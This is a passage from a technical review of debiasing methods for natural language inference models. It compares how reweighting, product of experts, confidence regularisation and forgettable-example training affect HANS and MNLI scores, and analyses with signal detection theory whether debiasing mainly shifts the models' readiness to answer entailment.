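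Suppose that, for one training pair, the weak model gives *entailment* a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each, while the main model still gives each label a third. Multiplying by a uniform distribution changes nothing, so p̂ equals the weak model's distribution. The gradient on the main model's score for the correct label is that label's probability under p̂ minus 1, so its size is 0.1 if the correct label is *entailment* and 0.95 if it is *neutral*. Under standard fine-tuning, it is 0.67 in both cases.

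The table also includes reweighting and a later stage of training, when the main model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct label and 0.05 to each of the others. The weak model's probabilities stay the same.

| Method | Uniform main model, label *entailment* | Uniform main model, label *neutral* | Main model at 0.9, label *entailment* | Main model at 0.9, label *neutral* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
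| Standard fine-tuning | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reweighting | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Product of experts | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

At the start, reweighting and the product of experts both favour the counterexample by 9.5 to 1. Once the main model gives *neutral* 0.9, little error remains for reweighting to correct. The product of experts, however, multiplies the main model's 0.9 for *neutral* by the weak model's 0.05, and its 0.05 for *entailment* by the weak model's 0.9. After normalisation, the two labels tie at 0.49, so training keeps pushing the main model long after it has the right answer.

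The product also lowers the scores of the two wrong labels unequally. On the counterexample, with a uniform main model, it lowers the score for *entailment* with a strength of 0.9 and the score for *contradiction* with a strength of only 0.05, while standard fine-tuning lowers each with a strength of 0.33. Since the weak model is absent at test time, the main model may become less inclined to answer *entailment* in general, as the sceptical view of debiasing would predict.

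He and colleagues show that if the weak model is uniform, the gradient is the same as in standard fine-tuning. If it gives the correct label a probability of 1, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from the pair. They illustrated this on SNLI by putting the name of a label in front of each hypothesis. When the name was correct for 90% of the training pairs and otherwise random, standard models lost about 20 points on a test with random names, while those trained with residual fitting lost about five at most. When the name was correct for every training pair, all the models could only guess. The method therefore needs some training pairs that the weak model gets wrong or is unsure about. These need not be counterexamples to the shortcut, because a pair on which the shortcut gives no clue has the same effect as in standard fine-tuning.

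### Learned mixin

The independence assumption behind the product often fails. Clark and colleagues tested a case in which a token at the start of the hypothesis usually indicated the correct label, but was random in a fifth of the training pairs. A second token at the end marked those pairs. The weak model received only the first token. The main model received both and learned to cancel the weak model's prediction where the first token was random. This left the main model biased against the shortcut when used alone. It gave the label indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for an unbiased model.

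Their remedy, the *learned mixin*, lets the main model decide how much the weak model counts for each pair:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b).

The factor g(x) is computed from the main model's last hidden layer with a function that keeps it positive. The method is the same as the ordinary product of experts when g is 1 and standard fine-tuning when g is 0. In the two-token experiment, g fell to 0 where the first token was random and averaged 1.91 elsewhere. The method had 75.8% accuracy on a test with a random first token, compared with 71.9% for the ordinary product and 63.2% for standard training.

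The extra freedom creates a new problem, because the main model can absorb the shortcut itself and set g to 0 everywhere. Clark and colleagues saw this happen in reading comprehension, where g averaged 0.13 on one test. They therefore added a penalty to the loss,

R = w H(softmax(g(x) log b)),

where H is the entropy of the weak model's scaled distribution and w sets the strength of the penalty. Entropy is highest when the distribution is uniform, which is what g = 0 produces, so the penalty keeps the weak model in play. With it, the average in the same reading comprehension test rose to 5.16. But the researchers had no separate data with a similar shift and chose w on the test sets themselves, as they acknowledge. The scores with the penalty may therefore be somewhat too high.

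### Confidence regularisation

Reweighting and the product of experts both leave the main model with little to learn from the pairs that the weak model solves. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed a method that keeps those pairs in use but asks for less confidence on them. It has four steps:

1. Train a teacher, a copy of the main model, on the full dataset by standard fine-tuning.
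2. Train a weak model on the shortcut's features and record β, the probability it gives to the correct label of each pair.
3. Flatten the teacher's probabilities for each pair by an amount that depends on β.
4. Train the main model to reproduce the flattened probabilities in place of the original labels.

The flattened probability of label j is

S(t, β)ⱼ = tⱼ^(1−β) / Σₖ tₖ^(1−β),

where t is the teacher's distribution. Suppose the teacher gives *entailment* 0.98 and the other labels 0.01 each, and β is 0.9. The target becomes about 0.44 for *entailment* and 0.28 for each of the others. If β is 0.05, the target for the correct label stays near 0.98. *Entailment* is still the most probable label on the easy pair, so the main model continues to learn the right answer from it, but less firmly.

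Part of the benefit comes from training on the teacher's probabilities, even without correcting for the shortcut. When Utama and colleagues trained the main model on unflattened probabilities, with no weak model involved, accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 64.4%. It rose to 65.3% when they kept the original labels and used the flattened probabilities only as weights, and to 69.1% with the full method.

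### Further fine-tuning on forgettable examples

In *Robust Natural Language Inference Models with Example Forgetting*, Yaghoobzadeh, Tachet and colleagues (2019) change the training schedule but not the loss. Their method relies on *forgettable* examples, which a model either classifies correctly at some point in training and wrongly later, or never classifies correctly.

To find such examples, the researchers train a simple bag-of-words model, which represents a sentence by its words without their order, and track its answers during training. Such a model will tend to get counterexamples to the overlap rule wrong, so many of them should end up in the forgettable set. Other hard pairs will too, including some with wrong labels.

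The researchers then fine-tune BERT on the full training set as usual and continue training it on the forgettable examples alone. They don't need to know what the shortcut is, because they use the simple model in place of that knowledge, as other methods use a briefly trained or very small BERT.

The first round of training is important because training on hard examples alone can teach the task poorly. As a comparison for their own method, He and colleagues deleted every MNLI pair that a weak model classified correctly and trained BERT only on the rest. Its accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs fell from 84.5% to 65.5% when the weak model saw only the hypothesis, and to 51.7% when the weak model used hand-written features.

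### Generated and filtered data

Researchers can also change the dataset so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label, then fine-tune as usual. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) combined filtering with machine-written examples. They first listed features that should not predict the label on their own: single words and word pairs, the length of the hypothesis, word overlap, and the predictions of a BERT model that reads only the hypothesis.

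For each feature x and label l, they measure the correlation with

z = (p̂(l | x) − p₀) / √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n],

where n is the number of examples with the feature, p̂(l | x) is the share of them with label l, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, a third. McCoy and colleagues' counts for the lexical overlap rule in MNLI amount to 89% entailment among 2,419 pairs, which gives a z of about 58. A value above 2 would already be unusual if overlap had no relation to the label.

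The filter builds a new dataset in batches. Before each batch, it recalculates z on the examples accepted so far and lists the features most strongly tied to each label. It then rejects any new example that combines one of these features with its associated label. While high overlap is tied to *entailment*, the filter rejects entailment pairs with high overlap but can accept non-entailment pairs with the same overlap.

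Filtering alone would shrink the dataset, so Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write new examples. They trained it to avoid hypotheses that don't fit the given label, and discarded outputs that a separate NLI model rated as doubtful. The generator trained on SNLI had also learned the shortcuts, and the filter rejected about 85% of its output, so they trained the generator further to avoid the features that led to rejection.

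They tried several ways of combining the two kinds of data. One filters MNLI first and then adds generated examples that pass the filter. Another keeps all of MNLI and adds only generated examples that don't strengthen its correlations. Both produce about 744,000 examples, nearly twice as many as MNLI.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) uses a model's predictions to decide which examples to remove, so it doesn't require the list of suspect features that Wu and colleagues needed.

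### Original results on HANS and MNLI

The table lists the methods that change the loss or the data, with the scores their developers first reported for BERT-base. Each cell gives accuracy after standard fine-tuning and after debiasing. The MNLI figures are for held-out pairs from the training genres. The HANS figure for Sanh and colleagues is the mean of their scores on the dataset's two halves.

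| Method | Source | Must the shortcut be known? | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Clark and colleagues | yes | 62.4 → 69.2% | 84.2 → 83.5% |
| Product of experts | Clark and colleagues | yes | 62.4 → 67.9% | 84.2 → 83.0% |
| Learned mixin | Clark and colleagues | yes | 62.4 → 64.0% | 84.2 → 84.3% |
| Learned mixin with entropy penalty | Clark and colleagues | yes | 62.4 → 66.2% | 84.2 → 84.0% |
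| Residual fitting, hand-written features | He and colleagues | yes | F1 scores only | 84.5 → 81.7% |
| Confidence regularisation | Utama and colleagues, *Mind the Trade-off* | yes | 61.1 → 69.1% | 84.3 → 84.3% |
| Product of experts, briefly trained weak model | Utama and colleagues, *Towards Debiasing NLU Models* | no | 61.5 → 68.5% | 84.5 → 80.7% |
| The same with annealing | Utama and colleagues, *Towards Debiasing NLU Models* | no | 61.5 → 66.8% | 84.5 → 81.9% |
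| Product of experts, TinyBERT as weak model | Sanh and colleagues | no | 62.4 → 68.8% | 84.5 → 81.4% |
| The same with standard loss added | Sanh and colleagues | no | 62.4 → 67.9% | 84.5 → 83.3% |
| Filtered MNLI plus filtered generated data | Wu and colleagues | yes | 54.4 → 67.7% | 83.9 → 82.6% |
| Whole MNLI plus filtered generated data | Wu and colleagues | yes | 54.4 → 62.6% | 83.9 → 84.7% |

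Some debiasing methods require knowing the shortcut in advance because their weak model or feature list is built around it. The loss doesn't require this knowledge, since reweighting, the product of experts and confidence regularisation all work with a weak model that targets no particular shortcut. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models*, Utama and colleagues paired each of the three with the briefly trained BERT. Without annealing, which fades out the weak model during training, they reached between 67.7% and 68.5% or slightly more on HANS, about the same as with hand-written overlap features.

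The scores are a poor basis for ranking the methods. Wu and colleagues report the largest gain, 13.3 points, but they start from the lowest baseline, eight points below Clark and colleagues' baseline for what is nominally the same model. That difference is larger than most of the gains in the table. Comparisons within one laboratory are more reliable. Using the same hand-written weak model for each method, *Mind the Trade-off* reports 69.2% for the product of experts, 69.1% for confidence regularisation and 64.9% for the learned mixin. The first two are indistinguishable because the score for the product of experts varied by 2.6 points between runs.

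Overall accuracy on HANS also leaves open how much of each gain comes from answering *entailment* less often.

### The cost in in-distribution accuracy

Most of the methods lose between half a point and four points on MNLI. Some loss is expected, because the shortcut gives the right answer on most held-out MNLI pairs. But Utama and colleagues argue in *Mind the Trade-off* that a model that has become better at inference should still get right the ordinary pairs it got right before, even if a shortcut would also solve them. To them, a large loss suggests that debiasing may have just given the model a different bias.

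They traced the drop in MNLI accuracy under the product of experts largely to the pairs that the weak model could solve. Those pairs had contributed little to training, so the main model had not fully learned to solve them on its own. Adding the weak model back at test time restored accuracy on MNLI but returned accuracy on HANS to its original low level.

How much accuracy drops depends on both the weak model and the main model. In He and colleagues' experiments, the hypothesis-only weak model lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy by 0.2 points, while the two more accurate weak models lowered it by 2.4 and 2.8. The more useful information a weak model captures, the less training pushes the main model to learn it. Accuracy fell far more in networks without pre-training. With the hand-written features, ESIM dropped from 78.1% to 68.9% and Decomposable Attention from 72.2% to 58.8%.

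When Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a larger weak model of 41.4 million parameters, the main model's accuracy on MNLI dropped to 28%, below chance, and it answered *non-entailment* on nearly every HANS pair. A weak model that is too accurate solves most of the ordinary examples, so the main model learns mainly from the examples the weak model gets wrong. This makes the weak model hard to choose when the shortcut is unknown. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models*, Utama and colleagues chose one that was 60% to 70% accurate on training pairs it had not seen and gave more than 90% of its answers with a probability above 0.9. They could check both conditions without looking at HANS.

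Two adjustments recover some of the lost accuracy. Sanh and colleagues added the standard loss to the product's loss with a weight of 0.3, which regained two points on MNLI and gave up about one on HANS. The other is *annealing*, in which Utama and colleagues raise the weak model's probabilities to a power α and rescale them to sum to 1. They lower α steadily during training:

αₜ = 1 − (1 − a) t/T,

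where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and a is the final value. As α falls, the weak model's distribution becomes flatter and the easy pairs regain influence. With a = 0.8, the product of experts regained 1.2 points on MNLI and lost 1.7 on HANS. In a separate test on paraphrase data with reweighting, lowering a to 0 brought the model back to its original performance on PAWS. A model can therefore pick up the shortcut late in training if the easy examples return at full weight.

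Confidence regularisation avoided the loss of accuracy on MNLI but not on QQP. Accuracy on held-out QQP paraphrases fell from 88.4% to 85.0%. It fell further with the product of experts, to 80.8%, and with the learned mixin, to 77.5%. *Mind the Trade-off* suggests that flattening the targets for half of QQP left the main model with too little to learn from. Overlap features alone were enough to classify almost 80% of the QQP training pairs correctly, and the weak model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of all pairs, compared with 12% on MNLI.

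## The view that debiasing extends models to absent patterns

The hopeful view of debiasing is that a change in training can lead a model to learn a rule that also holds for patterns absent from its training data. The usual account, however, is that debiasing works by giving more weight to counterexamples, which implies that it should fail when the training data contain none.

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, started from the usual account, reached by Tu and colleagues, that pre-trained models do well on HANS because they learn from counterexamples. They looked for a way to train more on such pairs, and gave BERT a second round of fine-tuning on forgettable examples, which are those that a simple bag-of-words model forgets or never learns. They found 63,390 of these in MNLI. Across the whole MNLI training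 set, the two sentences of an entailment pair share on average 33% of their combined vocabulary, compared with 22% for other pairs. Among the forgettable examples, entailment pairs share less than other pairs, at 26% compared with 30%.

The second round raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.9% to 70.5%. A second round on the same number of random pairs raised it only to 63.6%, so extra training does not explain the gain. Counterexamples to word overlap may not explain it either, because forgettable examples differ from random ones in other ways. For instance, words such as "not" and "never" occur in 31.5% of the contradictions in MNLI and 10.4% of its other pairs. Among the forgettable examples, they occur in 9.9% of the contradictions and 11.5% of the other pairs.

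Sanh and colleagues explain the product of experts similarly, arguing that training on the pairs the weak model gets confidently wrong teaches the main model not to rely on the shortcut. They put a digit in front of the hypothesis in 20,000 MNLI pairs, much as He and colleagues had done with label names. The digit indicated the correct label with a fixed probability. When that probability was at least 60%, the product of experts lost less accuracy than standard fine-tuning. As it approached 100%, few pairs contradicted the digit, and the product of experts lost accuracy too.

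### Deleting counterexamples from the forgettable set

Rajaee and colleagues tested the usual account by deleting counterexamples from the forgettable set. Of the roughly 66,000 MNLI pairs in that set, 782 (1.2%) had complete word overlap but no entailment. Tu and colleagues counted 727 such pairs in all of MNLI, so the two groups must have matched words differently. Even so, these pairs appear to be about six times as common in the forgettable set as in the full training set.

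The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on all of MNLI, then ran the second round on the forgettable set with one group of pairs removed. They did this separately for four groups. Two were non-entailment pairs, either with complete overlap or with at least 80%. The other two were entailment pairs with little or no overlap, which contradict the opposite shortcut, that low overlap means *non-entailment*. The table gives averages over three runs. WANLI is a set of NLI pairs that GPT-3 generated and crowdworkers revised.

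| Training | Pairs deleted | MNLI | HANS | HANS+ | HANS− | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | – | 84.2% | 63.9% | 98.5% | 29.3% | 56.9% |
| BERT, second round on the full forgettable set | 0 | 82.7% | 73.8% | 91.8% | 55.9% | 59.0% |
| Without non-entailment, complete overlap | 782 | 82.8% | 71.7% | 93.2% | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| Without non-entailment, overlap of 80% or more | 6,350 | 83.2% | 72.3% | 93.5% | 51.1% | 58.8% |
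| Without entailment, overlap of 20% or less | 1,801 | 82.9% | 73.7% | 91.9% | 55.4% | 59.5% |
| Without entailment, no overlap | 482 | 82.8% | 73.8% | 92.1% | 55.5% | 59.3% |
| RoBERTa, standard | – | 87.2% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 48.2% | 59.7% |
| RoBERTa, second round on the full forgettable set | 0 | 85.6% | 78.9% | 88.1% | 69.7% | 62.0% |
| Without non-entailment, complete overlap | 782 | 86.4% | 79.1% | 92.1% | 66.1% | 62.2% |
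| Without non-entailment, overlap of 80% or more | 6,350 | 86.6% | 78.4% | 95.9% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| Without entailment, overlap of 20% or less | 1,801 | 86.1% | 79.3% | 89.8% | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| Without entailment, no overlap | 482 | 86.1% | 79.1% | 88.6% | 69.5% | 62.1% |

Overall accuracy on HANS hardly changed without the 782 counterexamples. The second round still raised BERT's score by 7.8 points, compared with 9.9 when they were included, and RoBERTa kept its whole gain. Rajaee and colleagues concluded that such pairs are not the main reason for the method's success. They wrote that this "opens up questions" about how NLI models extrapolate to unseen patterns and how debiasing improves their generalisation, which they left to future work.

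The counterexamples appear to matter more for the scores on HANS−. Without the 782 pairs, BERT lost about a fifth of its gain there. Deleting 1,801 low-overlap pairs lowered its score by only half a point, so the loss probably depended on which pairs were removed rather than how many. Without the 6,350 pairs, RoBERTa lost about two-fifths of its gain on HANS−, but its accuracy on HANS+ rose by nearly eight points, which kept the average steady. Counterexamples therefore account for part of the improvement on HANS−, but most of BERT's gain and more than half of RoBERTa's came from something else.

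In their abstract, Rajaee and colleagues write about debiasing methods in general, but they deleted pairs only for the forgettable-examples method. They tested longer training and the product of experts only on complete data. The product of experts gives counterexamples a more lasting influence, so deleting them might hurt that method more. The models had already seen the deleted pairs, because the first round of fine-tuning used all of MNLI.

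### Three explanations

The forgettable-examples method keeps most of its gain when researchers delete the counterexamples, at least when they delete them only from the second round. The gain should have vanished if it came from giving more weight to counterexamples.

Debiasing might instead weaken the model's reliance on the shortcut enough that it uses features learned in pre-training. The second round could do this without any counterexamples, because it leaves out most of the easy pairs on which the shortcut works. If so, the gain should remain when the counterexamples are deleted, but a model without pre-training should show little or no gain, because it lacks those features.

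The gain might also come from other hard examples that teach the same rule. For instance, a model could learn from a non-entailment pair with 70% overlap to check who did what to whom, which would also help it on pairs with complete overlap. If so, the gain should remain when researchers remove the counterexamples but disappear when they also remove the other hard examples.

The sceptical view offers a further explanation, that the model mainly learns to answer *entailment* less often.

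### Deleting hard examples of every kind

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, deleted far more of the training data. They used a network's internal representations to sort the MNLI training pairs into ten clusters, and counted a pair as a counterexample if its label was not the most common one in its cluster. Deleting the counterexamples left 79% of the training set. RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on the remainder scored 2.9% on HANS−, compared with 56.5% after training on all of MNLI and 55.7% after a random deletion of the same size. It scored 99.8% on HANS+ in all three cases.

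They then applied two debiasing methods to the reduced training set. One reweighted the pairs using a briefly trained weak model. The other trained only on the one-third of pairs for which the model's confidence in the correct label varied most during training. They tested on held-out pairs whose label was in the minority in their cluster.

| Training data and method | MNLI minority pairs | QQP minority pairs |
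|---|---|---|
| Reduced set, standard fine-tuning | 50.5% | 31.3% |
| Reduced set, reweighting | 50.7% | 33.1% |
| Reduced set, most variable third | 51.4% | 32.5% |
| Full training set, standard fine-tuning | 71.9% | 73.5% |

Debiasing recovered almost nothing, as the usual account predicts. The result also fits the idea that other hard examples produce the gain, because the deletion removed many kinds of hard pair besides those with high overlap. It fits less well with the idea that debiased models rely on pre-trained features instead, since RoBERTa-large has had a lot of pre-training.

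However, the deletion also left only one label in each cluster, so a model could label all the training pairs correctly just by recognising their clusters. This resembles Sanh and colleagues' experiment when the digit almost always matches the label. Word overlap in MNLI is different, because few pairs have complete overlap and the model can learn from the rest.

Reif and Schwartz also restored the deleted pairs gradually, using standard fine-tuning. Restoring 20% of them closed about half the gap between RoBERTa-large's score without the pairs and its score with the full training set, but the model still fell short of the full-set score with 70% restored. A small share of hard examples therefore makes a large difference. In Rajaee and colleagues' experiment, about 90% of the forgettable examples remained even after the largest deletion, which may have been enough to preserve most of the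 gain.

Hard examples alone are not enough, though. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT only on the forgettable examples, without the first round on all of MNLI, it scored 55.4% on HANS and 68.2% on MNLI. With the same number of random pairs, it scored 51.8% on HANS and 79.9% on MNLI. When they trained it only on a smaller set of examples that BERT itself had forgotten or never learned, it scored 37.9% on HANS, below the 50% it would get by always giving the same answer. The second round of the full method must therefore build on something the model learned in the first.

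Results from He and colleagues also suggest that some of the gain comes from hard examples other than overlap counterexamples. BERT improved most on HANS when the weak model used hand-written overlap features, but it also improved when the weak model read only the hypothesis. A hypothesis-only model cannot measure overlap, so it has no direct way to pick out overlap counterexamples.

### The role of pre-training

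If debiasing works by replacing the shortcut with pre-trained features, it should do little for a network without them. Clark et al. applied the product of experts to BERT and a recurrent network. BERT gained 5.5 points on HANS, and the recurrent network gained about three, reaching 53.7%. The smaller gain fits the prediction, but the recurrent network still improved somewhat without BERT's pre-training. The two networks also differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training. He et al. think pre-training makes a model more robust beyond the effect of debiasing, which would mean that debiasing does not work only by bringing out pre-trained features.

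Some evidence suggests that BERT can partly tell the entailment pairs in HANS from the others before debiasing. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues looked at the probability BERT gave to *entailment* after standard fine-tuning. It separated the two groups only with a very high threshold for counting an answer as *entailment*. After the second round of fine-tuning, on forgettable examples, the best threshold was the usual 0.5. Debiasing may therefore have helped BERT use a distinction it had already learned. But BERT could have learned it in either pre-training or the first round of fine-tuning, and the change in threshold also fits the sceptical view.

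It is less clear in what sense debiasing weakens the shortcut. Sanh and colleagues compared the losses of the main model and the weak model on the same test examples. The losses were less correlated when they trained the main model with the product of experts alone than when they added the standard loss, so the main model's errors were less like those of a model that relies on shortcuts.

However, *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that debiasing made the shortcut easier to detect inside the model. It used probes, small classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal representations whether a pair had the overlap or subsequence feature. Standard fine-tuning made these features easier to extract than in the pre-trained model, and every debiasing method made them easier still. Models that did better on HANS− also tended to represent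 the shortcut more clearly.

These findings are compatible if a debiased model detects complete overlap but no longer predicts entailment from that alone. A model may even need to detect such pairs to avoid predicting entailment too readily. A probe can show what information a model contains, but not whether the model uses it. The findings do rule out the simplest version of the explanation, in which debiasing erases the shortcut and leaves only better features.

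### What replaces a weakened shortcut

A model that stops using one shortcut may turn to another. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei tested this in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (2023), using six artificial tasks in which they controlled both the correct rule and the shortcuts. Three tasks used pairs of number sequences, to limit the influence of pre-training, and the other three used sentences. In one sentence task, the model has to tell synonyms from antonyms to judge entailment. For example, "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails the same sentence with "illness" in place of "sickness".

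They gave each task two shortcuts. The first was a particular token or word that appeared with one label, and the debiasing methods targeted it. The second was a match between parts of the two inputs, such as the same last number in both sequences, and the methods did not target it. They fine-tuned BERT in the standard way and with three debiasing methods (reweighting, the product of experts and confidence regularisation).

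They measured reliance on a shortcut by how often the model gave the label that the shortcut suggested. They made the shortcuts independent of the correct rule, so a model that ignored them would score about 0.5. With standard fine-tuning, reliance on the targeted shortcut was between 0.85 and 0.99. Reweighting and the product of experts reduced it to about 0.5 on every task. The table shows reliance on the hidden shortcut and accuracy on test pairs with neither shortcut. Each cell gives results for standard fine-tuning, reweighting, the product of experts and confidence regularisation, in that order.

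| Task | Reliance on the hidden shortcut | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Which first number is larger | 0.53 / 0.59 / 0.60 / 0.59 | 94.5 / 94.0 / 94.0 / 85.5% |
| Which sum of five numbers is larger | 0.61 / 0.90 / 0.63 / 0.56 | 83.0 / 80.1 / 80.8 / 76.8% |
| Whether a sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 0.69 / 1.00 / 0.99 / 0.76 | 49.9 / 49.9 / 50.0 / 49.9% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.75 / 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.83 | 67.6 / 67.1 / 70.1 / 66.6% |
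| Statements with "and" and "or" | 0.64 / 0.90 / 0.75 / 0.63 | 100 / 99.7 / 93.8 / 99.1% |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.73 / 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.65 | 50.2 / 51.1 / 50.6 / 49.8% |

Reweighting and the product of experts increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in all six tasks. On the two tasks that BERT could not learn, divisibility and pronouns, the model followed the shortcut almost completely. Confidence regularisation increased reliance in three tasks and reduced it in the other three, so Ravichander and colleagues' claim that debiasing consistently increases reliance is too strong for that method. Accuracy without shortcuts improved noticeably only on synonyms and antonyms, where it rose by 2.5 points under the product of experts. Ravichander and colleagues report that their conclusions also held for DeBERTa-large, a newer model.

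If the researchers had tested only for the targeted shortcut, debiasing would have looked successful. A better score on HANS could be misleading in the same way if the model has switched to another cue that happens to work on HANS. That cue would have to distinguish the two halves of HANS, because both have complete overlap.

Ravichander and colleagues then removed the hidden shortcut from the data, leaving only the targeted one. The only clear improvement was on comparing first numbers, where accuracy without shortcuts rose from 86.7% to 95.5% with reweighting and to 95.2% with the product of experts. On comparing sums, the product of experts lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 69.8%, and on divisibility and pronouns, accuracy stayed close to 50% with every method. So weakening a shortcut helps only if the model can learn the correct rule from its data.

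The gain on first numbers is evidence that debiasing can extend models to absent patterns. As Ravichander and colleagues describe the data, each targeted token appeared with only one label, so the training set apparently contained no counterexamples to the shortcut. The model could learn the correct rule from pairs without the token, and debiasing kept the token from determining its answers on pairs that contained it. Pre-training probably contributed little, since the inputs were strings of numbers. But the researchers gave the debiasing methods exact information about which pairs contained the shortcut, which is rarely possible with real data.

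As in this experiment, most pairs in MNLI do not have complete overlap. MNLI also contains wrong labels and other shortcuts, such as negation. When Ravichander and colleagues added wrong labels to the synonym task, models trained with reweighting or the product of experts relied more on the hidden shortcut. Wrong labels could be a particular problem for training on forgettable examples, because a simple model will often fail to learn wrongly labelled pairs, which then end up in the set used for the second round.

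## The view that debiasing moves errors from one label to another

On the sceptical view, a debiased model answers *entailment* less often but is no better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Standard BERT answers *entailment* on most HANS pairs, so giving that answer less often overall corrects many errors on HANS− and creates new ones on HANS+. Average accuracy rises if the corrections outnumber the new errors.

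Rajaee and colleagues report BERT-base's accuracy on both halves of HANS. Product of experts, which trains the main model in combination with a weak model that captures the shortcut, raised accuracy on HANS− from 29.3% to 62.2% but lowered it on HANS+ from 98.5% to 71.6%. The average rose only three points, to 66.9%. The forgettable-examples method scored 55.9% on HANS− and 91.8% on HANS+, so its average was higher, at 73.8%, even though product of experts would look better on HANS− alone.

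In the extreme case, the main model that Sanh and colleagues trained with their largest weak model scored 97% on HANS− and 3% on HANS+, for an average of 50%.

A rising average doesn't refute the sceptical view either, because a model could raise its average a good deal without learning anything new about inference. It could do this by changing its lowest-confidence *entailment* answers, which would create fewer errors on HANS+ than random changes would. Random changes can't account for the 71.6% under product of experts, since standard BERT would score 62% on HANS− but only 53% on HANS+ if it changed 47% of its *entailment* answers at random.

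### Separating ability from the readiness to answer *entailment*

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a way to separate the two. It assumes that each pair gives the model some amount of evidence for entailment, and that the model answers *entailment* when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence follows a bell curve for HANS+ pairs and another for HANS− pairs, with the same spread. The distance between the centres of the curves, measured in units of that spread, is the sensitivity, d′:

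d′ = z(A₊) + z(A₋),

where A₊ and A₋ are the accuracies on HANS+ and HANS−, and z converts an accuracy into a position on the standard normal curve. An accuracy of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1. Raising the threshold lowers A₊ and raises A₋ but leaves d′ unchanged. A model that can't tell the two halves apart has a d′ of 0, whatever its threshold.

For standard BERT, z is 2.17 on HANS+ and −0.54 on HANS−, so d′ is about 1.6. Rajaee and colleagues don't report d′, so the values in the table are this report's own calculations from their average accuracies.

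| Model and training | HANS+ | HANS− | Average | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 98.5% | 29.3% | 63.9% | 1.6 |
| BERT, 20 epochs | 99.0% | 32.6% | 65.8% | 1.9 |
| BERT, forgettable examples | 91.8% | 55.9% | 73.8% | 1.5 |
| BERT, product of experts | 71.6% | 62.2% | 66.9% | 0.9 |
| RoBERTa, standard | 98.5% | 48.2% | 73.3% | 2.1 |
| RoBERTa, 20 epochs | 97.8% | 48.2% | 73.0% | 2.0 |
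| RoBERTa, forgettable examples | 88.1% | 69.7% | 78.9% | 1.7 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 79.3% | 71.4% | 77.0% | 1.4 |

Neither debiasing method raised d′ for either model. For BERT, the forgettable-examples method left d′ about the same, and product of experts nearly halved it. Both methods moved BERT's threshold closer to the midpoint between the two curves. Under standard training, the threshold lay 1.4 units from the midpoint, on the side that favours *entailment*. The forgettable-examples method reduced the distance to 0.6 units, and product of experts reduced it to 0.1.

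On these assumptions, moving standard BERT's threshold to the midpoint could have given it an average of 79% on HANS with no further training. Neither debiasing method scored that high. This estimate fits the finding by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues that standard BERT could separate the two groups of HANS pairs, but only with a very high threshold for *entailment*.

The calculation does show improvement when a model improves. In Bandel and colleagues' results, longer training raised RoBERTa-base's d′ on lexical overlap pairs from 1.2 to 2.8, because the model gained far more on HANS− than it lost on HANS+. The model had only standard fine-tuning, so a large gain on HANS− can come with a better rule even without debiasing.

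Sanh and colleagues collected results for six versions of product of experts with BERT-base, which allow the same calculation.

| Version | HANS+ | HANS− | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning (Sanh and colleagues) | 98.1% | 26.7% | 1.5 |
| Clark and colleagues | 64.7% | 71.2% | 0.9 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 96.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Utama and colleagues | 86.1% | 55.2% | 1.2 |
| Utama and colleagues, with annealing | 88.4% | 47.1% | 1.1 |
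| Sanh and colleagues | 81.1% | 56.4% | 1.0 |
| Sanh and colleagues, with standard loss added | 94.5% | 41.4% | 1.4 |

All six versions have a lower d′ than the standard model, though four come from other laboratories with their own baselines. The versions that gained most on HANS− tended to lose most on HANS+.

### Weaknesses of the calculation

Near 100%, small differences in accuracy produce large differences in z. Standard BERT's accuracy on HANS+ varied by 1.2 points between runs. At 97.3% its d′ would be 1.4, and at 99.7% it would be 2.2. The gap between 1.6 and 1.5 for BERT is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the drop to 0.9 under product of experts is probably too large for this variation to explain.

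HANS also pools thirty templates, and a model may have a different threshold for each. Pooling them can lower d′ even if the model separates the pairs well within each template. We can partly check this with Sanh and colleagues' results for each shortcut. Under product of experts, d′ fell from 1.1 to 0.7 on subsequence pairs and from 1.6 to 1.1 on constituent pairs, so pooling the three shortcuts does not explain the whole fall. Pooling templates could still contribute, because each of these groups mixes ten of them.

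The assumption of equal spread matters most. If the evidence varied about 1.9 times as much for HANS− pairs as for HANS+ pairs, a change of threshold alone would turn standard BERT's scores into those under product of experts. Product of experts would then have left BERT's ability to tell the two halves apart unchanged. On the same assumption, moving the threshold until standard BERT scored 55.9% on HANS− would give 81% on HANS+. The forgettable-examples method reached 91.8% on HANS+ at the same HANS− score, so it would still have made BERT better at telling the two halves apart.

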